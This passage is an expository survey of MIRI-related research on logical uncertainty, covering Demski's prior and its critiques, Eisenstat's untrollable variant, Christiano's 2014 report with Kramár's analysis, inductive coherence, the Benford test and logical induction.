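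Demski argued for the equivalence in both directions but considered the argument too informal to count as a proof. In one direction, a program can read random bits as sentences, derive their consequences, and print every bit of the sequence that follows from them. An inconsistent theory eventually produces conflicting pairs and is removed. In the other direction, first-order logic can describe any computation, and the description grows in proportion to the length of the program. Because this growth multiplies the exponent in 2⁻ᵏ, Demski expected exponential equivalence rather than equivalence up to a constant factor.

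### Learning general laws

At the end of the paper, Demski concedes that seeing more and more instances of a law need not make its probability approach 1. He says this "fits with the semantics of first-order logic" but seems undesirable in other cases.

The clash between the Gaifman condition and the strong Cournot condition does not explain this, because it arises in languages that are short of names, and Demski's language has infinitely many constants. The cause is the names that the instances leave out. Suppose someone checks the property B for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let d be one of the spare constants, and let θ be the sentence

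B(0) ∧ ∀x (B(x) → B(S(x))) ∧ ¬B(d).

This is consistent, because d may name an object that one never reaches by counting up from 0. Hence P(θ) is at least μ(θ), which is positive. But θ implies every one of the instances B(0), B(1), B(2), … and contradicts the law. So for every n,

P(∀x B(x) | B(0) ∧ … ∧ B(n)) ≤ 1 − P(θ).

The result is different if the instances run through every name in the language. Suppose the procedure has kept "something lacks B". It can then consistently add "c lacks B" for any constant c that the kept sentences do not mention. The draws keep introducing new constants, and if the average sentence length is finite, the chance that a draw introducing a new constant c adds "c lacks B" never falls below some fixed positive number. The procedure therefore eventually names an exception with probability 1. The same argument works for any other property, so the prior satisfies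 the Gaifman condition, and by the theorem of Hutter and colleagues it can confirm every law that has a model.

This is little help in arithmetic, where the spare constants may refer to nonstandard numbers and nobody can check B(d) by calculation. The consistency of Peano arithmetic therefore stays uncertain. The theorem of Sawin and Demski would apply to a prior that became certain of every true Π1 sentence.

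### The 90% objection

In December 2013, MIRI held a workshop on priors for mathematics, and Jeremy Hahn wrote up some of the results in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. Hahn considered Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of the existing ones, but Paul Christiano had found a problem with it. A reasoner who learns that 90% of a long series of statements are true, and knows nothing else about them, should give each one a probability of about 0.9.

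Suppose there are no axioms about φ, and that for each n from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, φ(n) and ¬φ(n) are equally likely to be drawn. Each φ(n) then has probability 1/2. If we condition on the sentence that exactly 90% of these statements are true, then in Hahn's account the procedure settles roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ as if by tossing a fair coin. About 10⁹⁹ of those come out false, which is as many as the condition allows, so the rest must be true. If the statements came up in random order, each would have probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But those with short descriptions tend to come up first, so they get a probability of about 0.5.

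A large number can have a short description. Hahn's example, in effect, multiplies a tower of powers of 7 by π, rounds down, and keeps the last hundred digits. The result has a short description but otherwise looks like any other hundred-digit number. Hahn argued that someone using Demski's prior would be very confident that exceptions to a statistical trend are concentrated among the cases with short descriptions, even when these cases have nothing else to do with the trend.

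In an online discussion of the workshop, a critic replied that Hahn had conditioned incorrectly. If the procedure draws only the statements and their negations, all combinations of truth values are equally likely beforehand. Conditioning removes the combinations that contradict the information and leaves the rest equally likely, so every statement gets a probability of exactly 0.9. The critic gave the example of three statements, a, b and c, exactly one of which is known to be true. Correct conditioning gives each a probability of 1/3. Hahn's method in effect starts by tossing a fair coin for a, which uses P(a) instead of the probability of a given the information.

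Hahn conceded that the note might contain a mistake, having written it in a hurry, and gave a better example. The procedure also draws sentences about statistics. Let q be "exactly one of a, b, c is true", and suppose the draws settle a first, then q, then b, then c, with equal chances wherever both answers are consistent. There are three ways for q to be true:

- a is true (1/2) and the procedure keeps q (1/2), which makes b and c false. The probability is 1/4.
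- a is false (1/2), the procedure keeps q (1/2), and b is true (1/2), which makes c false. The probability is 1/8.
- a is false (1/2), the procedure keeps q (1/2), and b is false (1/2), which makes c true. The probability is 1/8.

In total q has probability 1/2, and dividing by this gives

P(a | q) = 1/2, P(b | q) = 1/4, P(c | q) = 1/4.

This conditioning is correct, but the statement that comes first still gets more than its share of the probability. If the draws instead settle a and b before q, each of the three cases has probability 1/8, and conditioning again gives each case 1/3.

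In the large example, the statistical sentence is far more likely to have been drawn early than not. It is short, while most of the 10¹⁰⁰ statements need about a hundred digits to write their number. If no general sentence came up early, 90% of the statements could turn out true only by luck, like getting 90% heads in 10¹⁰⁰ tosses of a fair coin. The probability of that is about 2 to the power of −0.53 × 10¹⁰⁰.

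Demski found Hahn's example clarifying but was not sure how much it mattered. Other general sentences can also come up early, such as "φ holds of exactly the numbers not divisible by 10", which is short and fits the 90% figure perfectly. Demski expected rules like this to have much more probability than theories that settle 10⁹⁹ simple cases one by one, and he thought Hahn had estimated the probability of φ(n) from an unrepresentative subset of theories. Averaging over many simple rules might bring the probability of a case with a short description close to 0.9, but Demski did not do the calculation.

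Another comment described a case with no simple rule, in which the statements behave like independent random events, each true with probability 0.9, and the reasoner has already seen a very large number of them. Demski answered that partial theories could help. If φ(x) holds whenever F(x) or G(x) does, and nothing else is known about F and G, then φ(x) has probability about 3/4. A third such property raises this to 7/8, and other combinations come closer to 0.9. He granted that the simpler statements might still end up closer to 50%.

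*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* later gave a pessimistic argument about a version in which random programs write out whole lists of sentences. The argument uses a sequence that records tosses of a coin with a 30% chance of "true". Programs that predict every toss lose weight whenever they are wrong, so after 1,000 tosses even a well-calibrated group of them retains only about 2⁻⁸⁸¹ of its original weight. A program that makes no predictions before toss 1,000 has lost no weight through errors, and having to contain the number 1,000 multiplies its weight by perhaps 2⁻²⁰. Programs of this second kind therefore dominate the prediction for the next toss, although their predictions don't use the earlier tosses. The argument is a sketch with an acknowledged gap, because it does not cover programs that predict some tosses and skip others. The paper suggests, without working it out, that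 Demski's original prior has the same fault. No one has proved what probability that prior gives a briefly describable φ(n) after conditioning on the 90% figure.

Another participant in the discussion suggested drawing sentences uniformly from a finite list. This would remove the bias towards cases with short descriptions, but also the preference for simple laws that lets the prior learn. Hahn favoured changing the evidence instead, to "a φ(i) chosen at random according to μ is true with probability 90%". The language would then need a symbol for μ, and the coherence rules would have to cover it.

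### Eisenstat's variant

In 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a variant by Sam Eisenstat that keeps the random draws but weakens the test in step 2. A new sentence only has to be propositionally consistent with the earlier ones, meaning that the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if" reveal no contradiction when each quantified sentence is treated as a single unit. A ∧ B and ¬A fail this test, but "everything has property P" and "0 lacks property P" pass it, even though they contradict each other in first-order logic. A truth table can decide every case, so the variant needs no halting oracle.

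A program can therefore compute the prior's probabilities to any desired accuracy and can determine when it has reached that accuracy. Suppose μ(A) and μ(¬A) are both 0.01. Every draw has at least a 1% chance of settling A, so the chance that A is still unsettled after 1,000 draws is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The program can add up the probabilities of all the ways the first 1,000 draws lead to A and ignore later draws.

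If the prior were computable, it would be open to the manipulation that *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes. The paper gives a short proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Learning A → B changes the odds of A from P(A) / P(¬A) to P(A ∧ B) / P(¬A), which multiplies them by P(B | A). There is always a theorem B for which this factor is at most 1/2. Otherwise, comparing P(B | A) with 1/2 would separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, which no program can do. Ten well-chosen theorems therefore reduce even odds to less than 1 in 1,000, and a similar method raises them again.

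Eisenstat avoided this by changing what a proof counts as evidence for. In Demski's version, learning ψ means learning that ψ occurs somewhere in the random sequence. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive, so that learning ψ as the nth theorem means learning that the nth sentence is ψ. After n theorems, the probability of A is then the chance that A turns up when the draws continue from that point. This keeps the probability of an unsettled A within fixed bounds:

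μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(¬A),

whatever anyone has proved so far. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic eventually arrives, the probabilities converge to a fully coherent distribution over the complete theories that extend it. This limit depends only on which sentences arrive and not on their order, even though the test in step 2 ignores quantifiers.

The bounds are weak for most sentences. A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a μ above any given level. At most 100 sentences have a μ of 0.01 or more, and for nearly all the others the guarantee allows the probability to swing across the whole range from 0.01 to 0.99. A reasoner with this prior also cannot learn that someone is selecting the proofs. Even after a long run of hand-picked theorems, the reasoner still treats the next one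 as a random draw from μ.

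## Assigning probabilities before a proof is found: Christiano's 2014 report and what followed

Convergence alone doesn't help a reasoner who has an hour to work on the 10^100th digit of π, because a computable approximation can give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof. One could also require the nth estimate to give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues attribute this approach to Demski and note that it doesn't solve the problem, because theorems with longer proofs can still be given any probability.

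### Coherence within a finite set of sentences

In his 2004 paper on limited resources, Gaifman relaxed the coherence requirement. The reasoner can keep a finite set S of sentences in mind, and the probabilities only have to respect a proof if every line belongs to S. Two provably equivalent sentences may therefore have different probabilities if every proof of their equivalence includes a sentence outside S.

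For example, suppose S contains the ten sentences "the digit is 0", …, "the digit is 9", and the few others needed to show that exactly one of the ten is true. Giving each digit a probability of 1/10 breaks no rule, because the calculation that determines the digit involves far more sentences than S contains.

The participants in MIRI's December 2013 workshop used a similar definition, which Hahn wrote up. Their S contains the negation of each of its sentences, and a sentence ⊤ that is always true. They required three things:

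- P(⊤) = 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), if all the sentences involved are in S.
- P(φ) = P(ψ), if a proof written entirely with sentences in S shows that φ and ψ are equivalent.

They also wanted a program to be able to compute the prior from S and quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom. As S grew to include the whole language, they wanted the probabilities to approach a coherent limit that did not depend on the order in which sentences were added. Demski's process is easy to adapt to a finite S. The adapted process draws sentences from S, skips those already settled, and stops when none are left. Hahn thought a program could compute the resulting prior, but probably not quickly, and saw no fast way to update it.

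Christiano suggested choosing the coherent P that maximizes a function resembling entropy. In the version that Hahn called naive, this function is

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where the sum runs over S and μ(φ) is 2 to the power of minus the length of φ. (Hahn's note omits the minus sign, without which the maximum would push probabilities towards 0 and 1.) If φ and ¬φ have the same weight, together they contribute most when each has probability 1/2.

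Like Demski's prior, this version gives short sentences probabilities closer to 1/2 than they should be. Suppose that exactly one of a, b and c is true, and count only these sentences and their negations. With equal weights, the maximum assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three. But if a is shorter and has twice the weight of the others, the maximum assigns about 0.40 to a and 0.30 to each of b and c. Hahn did not consider any of the workshop's ideas polished enough to be a complete proposal.

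### Christiano's report

Christiano was a student at the University of California, Berkeley, when MIRI released *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* in 2014. According to its abstract, the report gives a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them on observations. The main difficulty was relaxing the requirement of logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited computing power, while still allowing useful inferences and correct updates.

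This difficulty remains even for finite sets of sentences. A full probability distribution over n sentences assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ ways to make them true or false. Section 2.4 of Christiano's report uses far fewer numbers, only P(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) for each pair of sentences, which is P(φᵢ) when i = j. For 100 sentences, that is 5,050 different numbers, compared with about 10³⁰ for a full distribution.

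Not every table of numbers can be such a record. Let Xᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, so that P(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) is the average of XᵢXⱼ. For any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the square of c₁X₁ + … + cₙXₙ is at least 0, and so is its average:

Σ cᵢcⱼ P(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. A symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, and a program can check for it efficiently. Suppose someone gives three mutually exclusive sentences a probability of 1/2 each. If the record also includes ⊤, the choice of 1 for ⊤ and −1 for each of the three sentences makes the sum 1 − 3 + 3/2 = −1/2, which exposes the mistake.

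Some impossible assignments pass this check. If P(A) = 0.2, P(B) = 0.8 and P(A ∧ B) = 0.3, the matrix is still positive semidefinite, even though a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

A positive semidefinite matrix can always serve as the covariance matrix of a normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Christiano's report takes the one with mean 0 and the stored matrix as its covariance. This replaces a distribution over 2ⁿ combinations of truth values with one over n real numbers, which is much easier to work with. In particular, the relative entropy of one such distribution with respect to another has an explicit formula. If their covariance matrices are A and B, it is

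½ [trace(B⁻¹A) − n + log(det B / det A)].

Computing this takes roughly n³ steps. The report uses relative entropy to define the updated probabilities. After an observation, the reasoner moves to a nearby matrix that agrees with it.

### Kramár's analysis

János Kramár examined this method after discussing it with Charlie Steiner at a MIRI workshop on logical uncertainty. Kramár pointed out that Christiano's update does not reproduce the usual rule for learning φ₁, which replaces P(φᵢ) with P(φᵢ ∧ φ₁)/P(φ₁). Christiano acknowledges in the report that his way of defining updated probabilities is unfamiliar.

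The simplest update of this kind shows how the two can differ. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and each have probability 0.5, so P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = 0.25. In the matching normal distribution, X₂ equals 0.5X₁ plus an independent remainder with variance 0.375. Learning φ₁ raises the variance of X₁ from 0.5 to 1. The closest normal distribution with mean 0 keeps the relation between X₁ and X₂, so the variance of X₂ becomes 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. This variance represents the probability of φ₂, so learning φ₁ has raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.625, even though φ₁ is irrelevant to φ₂. The usual rule leaves it at 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

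Kramár proposed a repair that uses a normal distribution with mean P(φᵢ) for each Xᵢ and covariance P(φᵢ ∧ φⱼ) − P(φᵢ)P(φⱼ) for each pair. Conditioning on X₁ = 1 now gives Xᵢ the mean

P(φᵢ) + [P(φᵢ ∧ φ₁) − P(φᵢ)P(φ₁)] / P(φ₁) = P(φᵢ ∧ φ₁) / P(φ₁),

as the usual rule requires. But the repair has a problem of its own, as Kramár also showed. Take three sentences that each have probability 1/3, and let each pair be jointly true with a small probability ε. Conditioning on the first two gives the third a "probability" of

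(15ε − 1) / (1 + 9ε).

This is negative whenever ε is below 1/15, and for ε = 0.01 it is about −0.78. The reason is that X₁ + X₂ + X₃ has mean 1 and variance only 6ε, so under the normal distribution the sum is almost certainly close to 1. If the first two are both 1, the third has to be close to −1. A normal distribution allows this value even though a truth value can't be −1.

The repair also gives the wrong uncertainty after a single observation. If the probability of φ₂ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the variance of its truth value should rise from 0.09 to 0.25, but conditioning a normal distribution never increases a variance.

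One can keep every probability between 0 and 1 by returning to actual truth values and choosing the maximum-entropy distribution that matches the stored pairs. Conditioning on a sentence then means fixing its truth value. But calculating the probability of any one sentence requires a sum over all combinations of truth values for the others. There is no efficient way to do this in general, though it is easy when the links between sentences form no loops. Kramár also considered maximizing entropy over only three sentences at a time, which requires solving a cubic equation, but did not know whether the updated matrix would remain positive semidefinite.

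### Mathematical theories as hidden structure

The other theme of Christiano's report is how observations of the physical world can be evidence about abstract mathematics. Its abstract describes mathematical theories as "latent structure constraining physical observations". Latent structure is structure we don't observe directly but that explains a pattern in what we do observe.

Suppose a machine checks one even number after another and turns on a lamp if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody observes the universal sentence "every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes", only the lamp. But the sentence, together with the assumption that the machine works, predicts that the lamp will stay dark. Say the reasoner starts with a probability of 0.8 for the sentence, and thinks that if it is false, there is an even chance that the machine would have found an exception by now.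 If the lamp is still dark, the probability rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

A logically omniscient reasoner is already certain of the result of every check, so it would learn nothing about arithmetic from the lamp. Someone who has not done the checks can learn from the lamp, even if they cannot follow the machine's calculations. The lamp is weaker evidence if the machine might be faulty.

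Christiano's report left the broader question open, and in January 2015 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote in a MIRI report that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

### Inductive coherence

The research of 2015 and 2016 approached the finite-time problem through infinite lists of sentences. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Scott Garrabrant contrasts this with two older approaches. One assumes logical omniscience and assigns probabilities only to sentences that the axioms leave open. The other considers only a finite set of sentences or rules.

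Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a list that a program can write out quickly, meaning that it produces φₙ within a time that is polynomial in n. Deciding whether φₙ is true may take far longer. Ordinary convergence concerns the later and later estimates of one fixed sentence, while the new requirements concern Mₙ(φₙ), the nth estimate of the nth sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues call an approximation inductively coherent if it meets three conditions for all lists of this kind:

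1. Mₙ(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction.
2. Mₙ(φₙ) converges if each φₙ provably implies φₙ₊₁.
3. Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) tends to 1 if, for each n, there is a proof that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

For example, let f be a slow program that outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Let φₙ be "f(n) = 0", let ψₙ be "f(n) = 1", and let χₙ be "neither". The third condition implies that the estimates for "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" must eventually have a sum that stays below 1.3, or below any other number greater than 1, even if f(n) takes too long to run by stage n.

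Putting ⊥ in place of ψₙ and χₙ gives a stronger result. If every φₙ is a theorem, Mₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1, however fast the lengths of the proofs grow. Suppose a program g calculates n² very slowly. Another program can quickly write the list "g(1) = 1", "g(2) = 4", "g(3) = 9", ..., so an inductively coherent approximation must eventually give these sentences probabilities close to 1, even if g has not yet calculated the values. Since a list may also repeat a single sentence forever, the same conditions ensure that the probabilities are coherent in the limit.

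According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, inductive coherence began as a subgoal that nobody yet had an algorithm for, and a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modification of Demski's prior achieves it. The modified process draws random programs that write out possibly infinite lists of sentences, and keeps or discards each list as a whole.

Drawing programs helps because one short program can contribute infinitely many theorems. At stage n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ programs, runs each for 2ⁿ steps and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. If 20 bits are enough to specify the program that writes the list about g, the chance of having drawn it is about 63% at stage 20 and 99.97% at stage 23. A false list drawn earlier may conflict with it, but the search refutes and removes such lists as n grows. The theorems that remain then need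 no separate proofs. The guarantee covers the number of stages but not the running time, which may be exponential in n or worse.

Inductive coherence still does not give the digits of π a probability of 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues saw no reason to expect an inductively coherent approximation to learn that a computation outputs 1 on a tenth of its inputs when there is no quick way to tell which inputs those are. The argument about the coin with a 30% chance of "true" suggests that the modified prior fails to learn such frequencies.

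### The Benford test

A different test concerns frequencies. Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 0.301 for the digit 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law. One sequence of powers of 3 begins with 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. Its third term is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody is likely ever to know this term's first digit, but the term is a power of 3, so 0.301 is a sensible probability that the digit is 1.

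A program passes the Benford test of Garrabrant and colleagues if its probabilities for "the first digit is 1" approach log₁₀ 2 along this sequence, while its running time stays within a set limit. A program can pass by always printing that number, so they also defined a general version. It covers every list of decidable sentences that behaves like tosses of a biased coin: a proportion p of them is true, and no quick program can pick out a subsequence with a noticeably different proportion. More precisely, if a program W that takes K(W) bits to write picks out a subsequence, the proportion of true sentences among its first m members must differ from p by less than

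c K(W) √(log log m) / √m,

for some constant c. The bound shrinks at about the rate at which frequencies settle down in real coin tosses. It is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will find apparent patterns by luck. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the Benford sentences behave like this, which seems likely but has no proof.

Their algorithm looks for a suitable reference class, much as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For a new sentence, it tries short programs X that pick out a class containing the sentence, and other short programs Y that test whether part of the class behaves differently. If a proportion F of the Q decided sentences in both X and Y are true, the algorithm gives a candidate probability P the score

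max(K(X), |F − P| √Q / (K(Y) √(log log Q))).

A low score requires a simple class and a probability close to the observed frequency. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest score, and then chooses the P whose highest score over all Y is smallest. The penalty for a given error grows as evidence accumulates. If 30% of the decided sentences are true, guessing 0.5 makes |F − P| √Q equal to 20 after 10,000 sentences and 200 after a million. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm passes the general test, though it is far too slow for practical use.

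### Logical induction

The Benford algorithm was difficult to combine with inductive coherence. The algorithm gives each sentence a probability based on frequencies in a reference class and never revises it. Its guarantee covers only sentences in a coin-like list, and nothing makes the probabilities of other related sentences fit together, even in the limit. The modified Demski prior makes the probabilities of related sentences fit together logically but probably does not learn frequencies. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they did not yet know how to reconcile the two approaches.

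In November 2015, a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test brought a solution closer. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, the algorithm combined many hypotheses that could "sleep", that is, assign no probability to some sentences.

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), replaced hypotheses with traders. A probability is the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true, and a trader is a program that buys and sells tickets in response to the prices. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper's algorithm considers more traders at each stage and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

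This criterion covers both aims. If the prices of "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" kept adding up to $1.30, a trader could sell one ticket of each for every n. At most one pays out, so the trader would make at least 30 cents each time. If tickets for "the first digit is 1" kept selling for 50 cents while only 30% of those sentences were true, a trader could sell them for an average profit of 20 cents. To limit the risk, this trader would have to wait for some earlier bets to be settled before making more. The criterion rules out unlimited profits of either kind, so the prices must come to fit the logical relation in the first case and the frequency in the second.
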